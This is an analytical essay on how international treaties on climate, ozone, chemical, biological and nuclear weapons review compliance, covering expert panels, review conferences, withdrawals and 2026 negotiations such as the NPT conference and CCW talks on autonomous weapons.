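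By July 2026, twelve parties had not answered any of the Paris Agreement committee's messages. The committee's members disagreed about whether to name them publicly and postponed the decision. In September they agreed to name them, according to *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*, in which the Ukrainian site UA.News summarizes reporting by Climate Home News. By the time the annual report appeared, only the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea were still on the list. They were named in a note to the report, with an invitation to a meeting in early 2027.

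The list may have shrunk because some governments replied to avoid being named. But the July figure included parties that had missed either a pledge or a report, while UA.News describes the three as having submitted neither, so the two lists may have used different tests. The three also have little in common. Congo has been fighting a war in its east. North Korea has been under UN sanctions for decades, so being named in a climate report is unlikely to put much pressure on it.

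#### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding emission limits for industrialised countries, had a much stronger procedure. If an expert team could not settle a serious problem with a country's report, the case went to an enforcement branch, even if the country objected. The branch could suspend the country from the protocol's market in emission credits. It suspended Greece in 2008 over flaws in how Greece compiled its emissions inventory, and restored its access later that year after Greece had made changes. It later suspended several other countries, including Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine, which had large surpluses of credits to sell.

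A country that exceeded its emission limit was supposed to face a heavier penalty. It had to make up each excess tonne with 1.3 tonnes in the next period, on top of meeting any new limit it had accepted. But it could avoid the penalty by refusing to accept a limit for that period.

Canada left the Kyoto Protocol before the enforcement branch could penalise it for missing its target. It had promised to keep its average emissions in 2008–2012 at 6% below the 1990 level, but by 2010 its emissions were about 17% above that level. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced the withdrawal, arguing that staying would mean spending about C$14 billion on foreign credits. It took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the end of the period. The branch could not have ruled on Canada's target until experts had reviewed the final figures, years later.

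The contrast with Greece suggests that the branch worked best when it took away something a country wanted to keep. Greece could recover its market access by improving its inventory, while Canada could expect only a large bill. Governments did not copy the enforcement branch in the Paris Agreement. UN Climate Change's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (2025) reports that the Kyoto mechanism has concluded its work.

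### Accusations about weapons

Arms control treaties have fewer steps between asking a question and making a serious accusation. Article V of the BWC commits parties to consult each other about problems, and any party can request a formal consultative meeting, of which there have been two.

Cuba requested the first formal consultative meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention in 1997. It accused the United States of releasing crop-eating insects from an aircraft that flew over the island in October 1996. The US government replied that the pilot had only emitted smoke to make himself visible to a Cuban airliner. The parties to the convention examined documents from both governments, but they had no inspectors to send, and by then the insects had been spreading for months. The chairman reported that the parties could not reach a definite conclusion.

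The second meeting, in September 2022, considered Russia's claim that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine replied that the laboratories did public health work. Any finding required consensus, so Russia and the two countries it accused could each block one, and the delegations could not agree on any.

Russia then became the first state to use Article VI, which allows a party to take a complaint to the UN Security Council. It proposed that the Council set up a commission to investigate. On 2 November 2022 only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Most governments thought Russia's case was poor, but a strong one would have met the same obstacle, because each of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself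 or an ally.

The CWC's procedure is far more intrusive. Under Article IX, a party can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, declared or not, and the host must let the inspectors in. The host may cover equipment or restrict access to some rooms to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. To prevent abuse, the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours, but only by a three-quarters majority.

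No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, although several have accused others of breaking the treaty. When a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia but asked the OPCW only to identify the substance. The United States formally accused Russia in 2024 of using a choking agent in Ukraine, but it did not request a challenge inspection either.

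An accuser that requests an inspection may have to reveal how it knows about a site, and the host may clear the site before the inspectors get in. An inspection that finds nothing makes the accused look innocent and may prompt it to demand an inspection in return. Supporters of the procedure reply that its existence alone deters cheating. The lack of requests doesn't show whether they are right, because there would be none if the procedure deterred all cheating or if everyone was afraid to use it.

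CWC parties have other ways to put pressure on a government. In April 2021 they voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights after investigators concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons. BWC parties have no comparable investigators and have never agreed on such a finding.

### Monitors outside the treaties

Non-governmental groups do some of the work that official reviewers cannot. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of such groups, set up the Landmine Monitor in 1998 because the Mine Ban Treaty had no inspectorate. Its researchers combine official reports with news coverage and information from people in affected areas, and publish the results every year. They cover countries that have not joined the treaty or have stopped filing reports, which the treaty's committees cannot easily do.

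Yemeni government forces laid mines near the capital, Sanaa, in 2011, although Yemen was a party to the Mine Ban Treaty. Journalists and campaigners published evidence of this in 2013, which led the government to acknowledge a violation that November. The campaigners had no authority to demand an answer, but other parties could then use the treaty's meetings to ask Yemen for a plan to clear the mines and investigate those responsible.

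The Climate Action Tracker, run by the research organisations Climate Analytics and the NewClimate Institute, rates the targets and policies of about 40 countries, a judgement that Paris reviewers must avoid. Its five-step scale runs from "critically insufficient" to compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. When the tracker introduced the scale in 2021, only The Gambia received the top rating.

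The Tracker's ratings depend on contested assumptions about how much each country ought to contribute. A rich country with high past emissions looks worse if those emissions are counted, and researchers can defend several ways of counting them. The ratings also rely heavily on governments' own inventories, so the Tracker is better at exposing a weak pledge than a false figure. It passes judgement on governments, but they don't have to respond, so it is not a forum in Bovens's sense, to which they owe an account.

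### Leaving the treaty

A government that objects to these checks or their consequences can withdraw, as Canada did. North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT in 1993, after IAEA inspectors asked to see two sites it had not declared. It suspended that decision, then announced its departure in 2003. Even after it left, the Security Council imposed sanctions in response to its first nuclear test in 2006.

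Governments also leave treaties for reasons that have little to do with review. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. They feared a Russian attack and wanted the option of using mines, so a gentler reporting procedure would not have kept them in.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, and it rejoined on 19 February 2021. Donald Trump ordered the second withdrawal on the first day of his new term. The UN received formal notice on 27 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The United States had filed its first transparency report in December 2024, but the secretariat's list of completed reviews does not include it.

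In January 2026 Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement, and from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific panel. His administration gave up the American seat on the board of the Green Climate Fund. The convention requires a year's notice, so the United States remains a party throughout 2026 and still owes its yearly emissions inventory. It had already missed the April 2025 deadline for that year's inventory, which the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, obtained under freedom of information law and published.

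A future president could rejoin the Paris Agreement with 30 days' notice, but only while the United States belongs to the UN climate convention. Once the country has left the convention, it would have to rejoin that treaty first. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and American lawyers disagree about whether a president alone can withdraw from it and whether rejoining would require a new Senate vote.

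The American withdrawals stemmed from Trump's objection to the agreement itself, which he considers unfair and costly to American industry, not from fear of a penalty. If the United States had stayed and ignored every duty, it could have expected letters from the compliance committee, an invitation to talk and perhaps a mention in an annual report. Such mild procedures may well keep reluctant governments in a treaty, since the 45 parties without a new pledge in July 2026 had all remained. But the procedures cannot keep a government from leaving if it rejects the treaty's purpose.

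The withdrawal has also changed the collective figures. The UN estimated in 2025 that national pledges would cut global emissions by 10% by 2035, compared with 2019. The Straits Times' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) reports that the new estimate is 6%. The estimate fell partly because the UN no longer counts the American pledge, and partly because it now has pledges from many countries whose plans it previously had to guess. In July 2026 the compliance committee complained that the official register still labelled some pledges "active" for countries that were no longer parties, a group that includes only the United States.

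## Scientific panels and what they can make governments face

Unlike an expert review team, a scientific panel can tell all the parties at once how much the planet has warmed or whether a banned gas is still entering the air, regardless of what governments have reported. How easily governments can ignore the panel's findings depends largely on who sets its questions and who controls the wording of its answers.

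### How the IPCC writes a report

Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Hundreds of unpaid scientists read the published studies and assess the overall evidence, but the panel does no research of its own. Three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of warming, and ways to cut emissions. A synthesis report then combines their findings.

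The panel's rules of procedure, IPCC (2013), lay down this sequence:

1. A scoping meeting of experts drafts an outline. Governments then decide whether they want the report and agree on its contents, schedule and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. An elected bureau of experts chooses from the lists, and may add others, aiming for a mix of views, regions and experience.
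3. The authors write a first draft, and other experts normally have eight weeks to comment on it.
4. A second draft goes to both experts and governments, for at least another eight weeks. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who may not be among its authors.
5. Governments comment in writing on a short summary for policymakers, then meet to approve it line by line.

By contrast, governments "accept" the full report, which means that they consider it balanced and comprehensive but have not discussed its wording. The chapters remain the authors' responsibility. After acceptance, the authors may still change a chapter to make it consistent with the approved summary, but the rules require them to list any such changes. The summary must itself be consistent with the facts in the chapters.

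The approval meeting usually lasts about five days. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes how delegates go through a summary of some 30 pages, condensed from a report of more than 1,000. A delegate who wants to change a sentence has to argue from the report itself or from the rules, and the report's authors, who are in the room, judge whether the new wording still fits the evidence. This limits what governments can do, though delegates still make sentences vaguer and get some removed. In 1990 the meeting on the panel's first overall summary ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates shouting at each other at the front of the hall.

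One of the worst fights came in 2014, while governments were also negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. Rich countries wanted the summary to stress present and future emissions, while developing countries wanted it to stress historical ones. The way countries were grouped mattered because it suggested which countries should cut emissions most. Governments eventually removed figures from the summary that sorted emissions by countries' income, but these stayed in the full report.

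Hughes sees such fights as more than interference. About 60% of the authors who drafted the summaries for the last two assessments came from 14 countries, and a third came from the United States, Germany and Britain. For many developing countries, the approval meeting is the best chance to contest how scientists from richer countries have framed the problem.

### What approval commits a government to

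Scientists who have watched delegates delete their sentences often object that the procedure lets politicians edit science. The usual reply is that a government cannot easily dispute findings it has approved line by line. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025), in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, observe that negotiators in the UN climate talks do not usually question the view they agreed on in the IPCC. Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025), in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, argue that close links to the negotiations make governments' collective response answerable to the approved findings but also bring politics into the assessment.

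The commitment has limits. In October 2018 governments approved a special report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate summit in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" it. The United States had already said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. Still, the four governments objected to the word "welcome" and did not offer the summit a rival account of the science.

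On balance, the reply to the objection seems right about the approved text. Government approval makes the summary weaker than its authors would have written alone, but also harder for governments to disown. The weakening does limited damage because anyone can still read and cite the chapters. The procedure is much less effective against a government that wants to delay the findings.

### The dispute over the seventh assessment

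IPCC assessments are slow. The sixth ran from October 2015 to July 2023, nearly eight years according to CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion*. The seventh began that month, and governments still have not agreed when its main reports should appear.

The Paris Agreement's next stocktake is due at the climate summit in November 2028. In January 2024 governments decided that the IPCC's synthesis report would come out by late 2029, after the three working group reports, according to Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver 'synthesis' report only by end of 2029*, but they put off setting dates for those three. The scientists who chair the working groups have since proposed finishing all three by September 2028, in time for the stocktake. Opponents want the second and third, on impacts and on cutting emissions, to appear in 2029.

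*Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), a Reuters report, sets out the arguments over the 2028 date. India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China say scientists in poorer countries need more time to publish research and to fit unpaid IPCC work around their jobs. Russia adds that tying the reports to UN negotiations threatens the panel's independence. Supporters reply that some of the most vocal advocates of delay are big oil producers, which have an interest in avoiding pressure to cut emissions. Robert Vautard, one of the working group chairs, says the plan reflects the expected workload, not the date of the summit.

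The complaint about workload has some substance. In an older IPCC survey that Hughes cites, six of the 19 developing and transition countries that replied had not organised a national review of any product of the third or fourth assessment, so they could do little at an approval meeting beyond making general comments. However, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026), Zambia suggested keeping the 2028 date while avoiding overlapping reviews and giving developing countries more support, and Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo took similar positions. This weakens the claim that inclusion requires delay, although it doesn't prove that everyone who asks for more time is stalling.

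Governments normally settle such timetables in minutes, according to Vautard. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025) reported that a meeting in Lima failed to agree on one. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, left the timetable off the agenda for the next meeting, in Bangkok in March 2026, because he saw no sign of flexibility. *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton and Wilkins, 2026) describes how governments spent much of the first day arguing about whether to put it back, and then did. Germany and France also complained that the draft records of earlier meetings did not identify which country had said what. Saudi Arabia opposed even counting how many speakers had supported each position. Without country names in the official record, it is hard to hold any government responsible for the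 delay, and outsiders have to rely on reporters like Templeton and Wilkins.

In October 2026 the IPCC's meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth since 2024 to end without a timetable for its reports. This time governments also failed to agree on a budget, which put the panel's work in 2027 at risk. The United States, its biggest funder, had left in January. Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026) reports that governments agreed on a budget online on 4 December but put off the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March 2027. The budget is only about 10 million Swiss francs, according to El Comercio's *La ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos claves, pero no su calendario*. A French diplomatic source quoted there said that opponents of the 2028 date for the reports had wanted a partial budget to limit the panel's work,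 and gave up after China sided with the majority.

They may have got part of what they wanted. UA.News' *Климатическая группа ООН отложила финансирование ключевых встреч*, which relays reporting by Climate Home News, says that governments postponed funding for some of the meetings needed to prepare the main reports. That could make the reports miss the 2028 summit without any delegate changing the findings. Governments would then take stock using science assessed in 2021 and 2022, before the first calendar year in which warming averaged more than 1.5°C.

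### Panels that answer the parties' questions

The Montreal Protocol gives governments less control over the text. Article 6 requires the parties to reassess the protocol's controls at least every four years and to convene expert panels before each reassessment. One panel covers the state of the ozone layer and the gases that damage it, another covers the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and the third covers the technology and cost of replacing the gases.

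Between the four-yearly assessments, the parties put specific questions to the panels. A question typically starts as a paragraph in a decision of the yearly meeting. The relevant panel forms a small task force, which reports to a working group of governments the following summer. Delegates question the experts there, sometimes ask for more work, and take the answer to the next yearly meeting in the autumn. Governments can reject the advice, but they do not approve its wording.

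Expert advice can feed directly into a decision, as it did with methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil. After a ban took effect in rich countries in 2005, a government could still request an exemption for growers who had no workable alternative. Specialists under the technology panel examined each request, crop by crop, and recommended a tonnage, and the parties then decided. American exemptions fell from more than 9,000 tonnes for 2005 to a few hundred for 2016. Better alternatives explain much of that decline, but each year a government also had to defend its request to specialists who knew what those alternatives were.

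The technology panel includes experts from the industries that make or use the chemicals. Unlike most academics, they know what a factory can switch to and how quickly. They may also have a financial interest in the panel's conclusions, so members must declare their interests, and governments have argued about whether that is enough. The panel's assessments, produced every four years, inform the parties' decisions to tighten their phase-out schedules.

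### The missing CFC-11

CFC-11 was once widely used to make insulating foam. Every party was supposed to have stopped producing it by 2010, apart from small exempted uses. The figures governments sent to the secretariat showed almost no production after 2006, but measurements of the air contradicted them.

The gas survives in the atmosphere for about 50 years, so roughly one-fiftieth of it breaks down each year. Scientists can work out how much people are emitting from a simple balance:

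yearly emissions = amount that breaks down in a year − yearly fall in the total amount in the air.

If nobody emitted CFC-11, the amount in the atmosphere would fall by as much as breaks down. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators leaks the gas for decades, so some emissions were expected, but they should have declined slowly.

Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used measurements from remote stations run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, then only about half as fast. A simple model implied that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, or about 25%.

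The team considered innocent explanations. Changes in upper-atmosphere circulation could slow the gas's destruction, and more detailed models suggested that this might account for up to half of the apparent rise. Leaks from old foam seemed unable to explain the rest. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to new emissions in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, air rich in CFC-11 began to arrive together with other industrial pollutants, probably from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making the gas without reporting it.

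They could not identify who was responsible. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which lie downwind of China. It combined the pollution peaks with models of the wind to estimate that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of this increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The increase from eastern China accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The rest remained unexplained, partly because many other regions had no station near enough to detect a new source.

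In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a non-governmental group, reported that 18 Chinese companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam, because it was cheap and worked well. The Chinese government inspected more than a thousand firms and said it had found only a few offenders. This was hard to reconcile with the measured rise in emissions of several thousand tonnes. Foam releases its gas slowly, so a rise of that size implies a much larger amount of new production, which the technology panel estimated at tens of thousands of tonnes a year.

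The other parties responded in November 2018 with a decision that did not name China. They asked the science and technology panels to report on the emissions and their likely causes, and asked any government with relevant information to share it. China closed illegal production sites and tightened its inspections.

Emissions then fell quickly. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues estimated that global emissions had dropped by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the average before the rise. Park and colleagues (2021) found that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level and accounted for roughly 60% of the global drop, though with a wide margin of error. The timing strongly suggests that exposure and enforcement stopped most of the illegal production. But the scientific papers, the press coverage and the Chinese inspections all came within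 about a year of each other, so the timing can't show how much each contributed.

National reports had missed all of this. The discovery came from measurement networks whose data no reporting government could edit. The panels later turned scattered papers into a formal answer that the parties had asked for. Even so, about five years passed between the start of the rise and the first publication. The method also depends on the gas being unusual, in that it mixes through the whole atmosphere and has almost no natural sources. It would not detect a laboratory that grows bacteria, which leaves no such trace at a distant station.

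### Advice on what counts as a chemical weapon

The Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is much smaller than the climate and ozone panels. Its 25 members serve as individuals, though governments nominate them and the OPCW's director-general appoints them. The convention created the board so that the director-general could give the parties specialist scientific advice. The board helps the parties decide which substances inspectors should look for, how to analyse those substances, and whether a new production method makes the rules out of date.

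The director-general usually starts by asking the board a question. If the board cannot answer it at a regular meeting, a temporary working group studies it, often for two years, and may bring in outside specialists. The board then sends its recommendations to the director-general, who comments on them and passes them to the governments. The board also prepares a longer review of scientific developments for each review conference. Governments do not negotiate the board's text, and the treaty does not change until they act on the board's advice.

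The board can only assess what its members can find out. In its 2013 review it noted claims by a former Soviet scientist about a new class of nerve agents called Novichoks, but said it had too little information to comment on whether they existed. States that knew about the agents had evidently not told the board enough. Five years later someone poisoned Sergei Skripal with a Novichok, and the director-general asked the board for advice on new nerve agents. In November 2019 the parties added Novichoks to the convention's lists of controlled chemicals, the first time they had changed those lists.

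The board is now studying AI through a temporary working group that started in 2025 with a two-year term. The group is examining whether AI could help people design or make toxic chemicals, and whether it could help inspectors, for example by analysing samples or spotting anomalies in declarations. One reason for concern about misuse is an experiment reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022). The researchers took a model that normally steered drug research away from toxic molecules and set it to look for them instead. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make any of them, and making one would be a separate and often harder problem. The board has to judge how much AI reduces that difficulty, and published research on the question soon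 goes out of date.

### Credibility, acceptance and speed

The three designs gain and lose different things.

| | IPCC | Montreal Protocol panels | OPCW board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the task | Governments, from an outline by experts | The protocol and the parties' decisions | Mostly the director-general |
| Who writes | Hundreds of volunteer scientists | Scientists and industry specialists | 25 experts and working groups |
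| Government control of the text | Line-by-line approval of the summary | None | None |
| Time needed | Five to eight years | Under a year for many questions; four years for a full assessment | Months for simple advice; about two years for a working group |

A panel earns credibility by drawing on many independent experts and letting outsiders check its work, but the checking takes time. The IPCC's two main reviews together take about 16 weeks, not counting the time needed to revise chapters in response to thousands of comments. Political acceptance takes even longer, because governments need to read the drafts, consult their ministries and argue. A panel that skips these steps can report quickly, but a government that dislikes the findings can say it had no part in them.

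The ozone panels suggest that governments will act on science they have not approved line by line, but those panels had advantages that are hard to copy. The parties wanted answers to narrow questions about a limited number of chemicals, and the technology panel could often tell them what to use instead. Climate science bears on how countries produce energy and food, and on who should pay to change that. Governments therefore have much more reason to contest the wording, which makes their approval more valuable when they give it.

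Delay also does more harm in some fields than in others. The basic physics of warming changes little in five years, so an old IPCC report is still useful, though less so on recent emissions and the cost of new technology. Advice on AI or gene synthesis goes out of date much faster. Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell note that designers of new panels, including the UN's scientific panel on AI, have nevertheless looked to the IPCC. A panel can adopt the IPCC's broad membership and open reviews without its approval meetings, but those meetings are the main reason governments find the IPCC's summaries hard to disown.

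### The panel that biological weapons still lack

The Biological Weapons Convention has no standing scientific panel. Its parties rely on background papers and whatever individual governments choose to present, and they have discussed a permanent arrangement for well over a decade. In December 2022 their review conference asked a working group, which is also discussing verification, to design such an arrangement and a body to help countries cooperate on the peaceful uses of biology.

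Their main disagreement involves the same trade-off. Some governments want a small group of experts, much like the OPCW board, that could work quickly. Others fear that rich countries with large biotechnology industries would dominate such a group, and want a body open to experts from every party. Compromise drafts combine the two, with an open forum for discussion and a smaller committee to write the reports. That would probably be more widely accepted than a small board alone, but it would take longer to produce an answer.

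Many developing countries will not accept the science body without the cooperation body, and some governments also want progress on verification in the same deal. The working group decides by consensus, so an objection to one part can block the rest. A package that included both bodies failed in December 2024. By late August 2026, with one working group session left, governments had still not created the science body.

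## Review conferences and the power of a single objection

The consensus rule that has held up the BWC's science body also governs most review conferences in practice. One government can block a final document, a new negotiation or even the agenda, and the other parties may then wait five years for the next conference.

### From preparatory meeting to final gavel

The three preparatory meetings before an NPT conference last about two weeks each. Delegates are supposed to settle the agenda and agree on recommendations, but they usually settle only the agenda. The CCW has a short preparatory committee instead. According to the agenda in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the committee elects a chair, confirms the rules of procedure, adopts a programme of work and hears general statements of up to five minutes each.

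The conference opens with national statements, which take up much of the first week at an NPT conference. Ministers and ambassadors defend their own governments' records and criticise those of others. Committees then work through the treaty. The NPT conference has three, on disarmament, safeguards and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and each takes the articles on its subject. CCW delegates go through the convention and its protocols article by article. In the United Nations record of their 2006 conference, the president proposes a short paragraph on an article, the delegates approve it and it goes to a drafting committee. Some of these paragraphs only note what the article provides, but governments can also use this stage to ask why another party has not done what an article requires.

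Committees seldom resolve the hardest disputes, so the president writes a draft final document and revises it after talks with delegations. Square brackets mark words that a delegation still rejects. On the last day the president can put the text to the whole conference and, if nobody objects, declare it adopted. A government that dislikes a paragraph can keep quiet, or let the text pass and then read out its reservations, so consensus requires only that no government is willing to block the text.

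NPT parties have never adopted a final document by vote. The document is a political promise and does not amend the treaty. Non-nuclear states could easily outvote the five nuclear-armed parties on disarmament, but those five would then see little reason to carry out the result.

### What NPT parties agreed between 1995 and 2010

The treaty required its parties to decide by majority, 25 years after it took effect, whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. When they met in 1995, more than 100 governments signed a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension, so everyone knew how a vote would go. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, used that knowledge to get the parties to adopt a package without a vote. It combined the extension with a stronger review process, a list of disarmament principles and a resolution, which Arab states had demanded, in favour of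 a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

When the non-nuclear states agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, they gave up their best leverage, the threat to let it lapse. In exchange, they got regular occasions to question the nuclear-armed states about disarmament.

The 2000 conference went further, agreeing on 13 "practical steps". In one, the nuclear-armed parties gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. Others included bringing the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests into force and negotiating, within five years, a ban on producing material for bombs. The parties also promised to preserve the US–Soviet treaty limiting missile defences, but the United States left it in 2002. At the 2005 conference, the American delegation resisted reaffirming the steps, delegates spent much of the month arguing about procedure, and the conference ended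 without a substantive result.

The next conference, in 2010, adopted a plan of 64 actions: 22 on disarmament, 24 on non-proliferation and 18 on peaceful uses. It also called for a conference in 2012 on the Middle East zone. The parties could not agree on a review of the previous five years, so the president published one on his own responsibility and they merely took note of it.

No NPT conference has agreed on a substantive document since. The United States blocked the 2015 text over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). In 2022, Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

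Review conferences can reach consensus even when international tensions are high. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) gives the example of the 1985 conference, which reached consensus although nuclear arsenals were near their Cold War peak and Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted that conference to succeed. In 2022 only Russia blocked the text, but in 2026 several governments were prepared to block it.

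### New York, 2026

The 2026 conference opened on 27 April, two months after the United States and Israel had begun their second military campaign against Iran in less than a year. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and two nuclear-armed states had bombed Iranian facilities that were under IAEA safeguards. The quarrel began on the first day, when the American delegation objected at length to Iran serving as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents.

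The president, Vietnam's UN ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated his first draft early to leave time for bargaining. The text shrank from 13 pages to eight by the last version. Viet spoke of four versions, while Flatoff and Kimball count five, apparently because they include the original and four revisions.

Many of the cuts concerned disarmament. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first draft criticised the expansion of arsenals and mentioned a successor to New START and keeping nuclear weapons under human control. These passages were all cut. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, writes that the five nuclear-armed parties removed any passage committing them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to hold urgent discussions. A call for "constructive dialogue" remained. The five cooperated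 on these deletions even though they were accusing each other of arms build-ups and secret tests at the time.

The United States tried to remove the language supporting the test ban treaty, but most of the other parties insisted on keeping it, and it stayed.

Viet tried to win over the remaining objectors by deleting what they objected to. He dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons and a reference to safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia plant, apparently to satisfy Russia. This annoyed Japan, South Korea and several European states. Elbahtimy, who followed the last day in New York, thinks such deletions had left many of the treaty's usual supporters indifferent to whether the text passed (*The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, 2026). Removing a contested paragraph from a consensus document may satisfy the one government that objects, but it gives the others less reason to defend the document.

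By midnight before the last day, only the paragraph on Iran was still in brackets. It expressed concern about breaches of safeguards agreements in general and concluded that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on wording critical of Iran. Iran rejected it and complained that Viet had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities.

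Viet could have put the draft to the conference as it stood, which would probably have forced Iran to object in public. If he had removed the paragraph on Iran, the United States would probably have objected. On the evening of 22 May he announced that he would do neither. "No one [state] blocked consensus", he told reporters, because he had seen that there was no consensus and had not put the document forward. He said he had wanted to stay neutral.

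The American delegate replied that his government had been ready to accept the last draft and that Iran had held the conference hostage. Kimball puts more of the blame on the United States, for insisting on the sentence about Iran while keeping out any condemnation of its own attacks. Russia also regretted that Viet had not put the draft forward, but this meant less because by then no state had to decide on it.

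Viet's choice spared the objectors from having to explain themselves, which is one of the few penalties a conference of this kind can impose. However, a formal decision probably would not have saved the document. His choice of wording would also have determined which government was embarrassed, and both sides might have trusted a future president less.

The conference also failed to adopt a small reform that might have mattered more than most of the text. Earlier drafts would have required the nuclear-armed states to present their national reports in every review cycle and discuss them with the other parties. The last draft required this only for the next cycle and in a "private plenary", which Elbahtimy takes to mean without international organisations or campaigners. The United States proposed adopting this section as a separate decision, and Japan agreed. Russia and China refused to accept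 one part of the package without the rest. Chatham House also lists Iran as an opponent.

### Geneva, November 2026

When CCW parties met in Geneva on 16 November, their main task was to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes these as weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. An expert group had done the preparatory work, under a mandate that required it to adopt its report by consensus (United Nations, 2025). The experts had agreed on elements for an instrument but left open whether it should be legally binding.

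Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, wanted the conference to launch negotiations. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a treaty within a year and accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule. In October, 163 states had voted in the UN General Assembly for negotiations, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine abstained, including China and Iran.

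Russia stopped the conference on its first morning. It objected to letting observers such as the European Union and campaign groups take part in the debate, and without its consent the parties could not adopt the agenda. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) had reported the day before that diplomats expected this. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that the CCW's 2024 meeting became an informal gathering after Russia made a similar demand. Such disputes may also have discouraged governments from presiding. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors these meetings, noted in 2025 that the Eastern European states had given up their turn to nominate a president for the review conference. Julien Thöni of Switzerland eventually took the job.

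The proposal to negotiate shrank as the week went on. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed talks on a legally binding protocol, to finish by 2028.
- By Thursday evening the key words were in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon the text on the screen was about a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand.
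- Around two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

The majority made nearly all of these concessions. Russia could keep refusing because a failed conference would have suited it at least as well as a strong mandate would have suited the others. Its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

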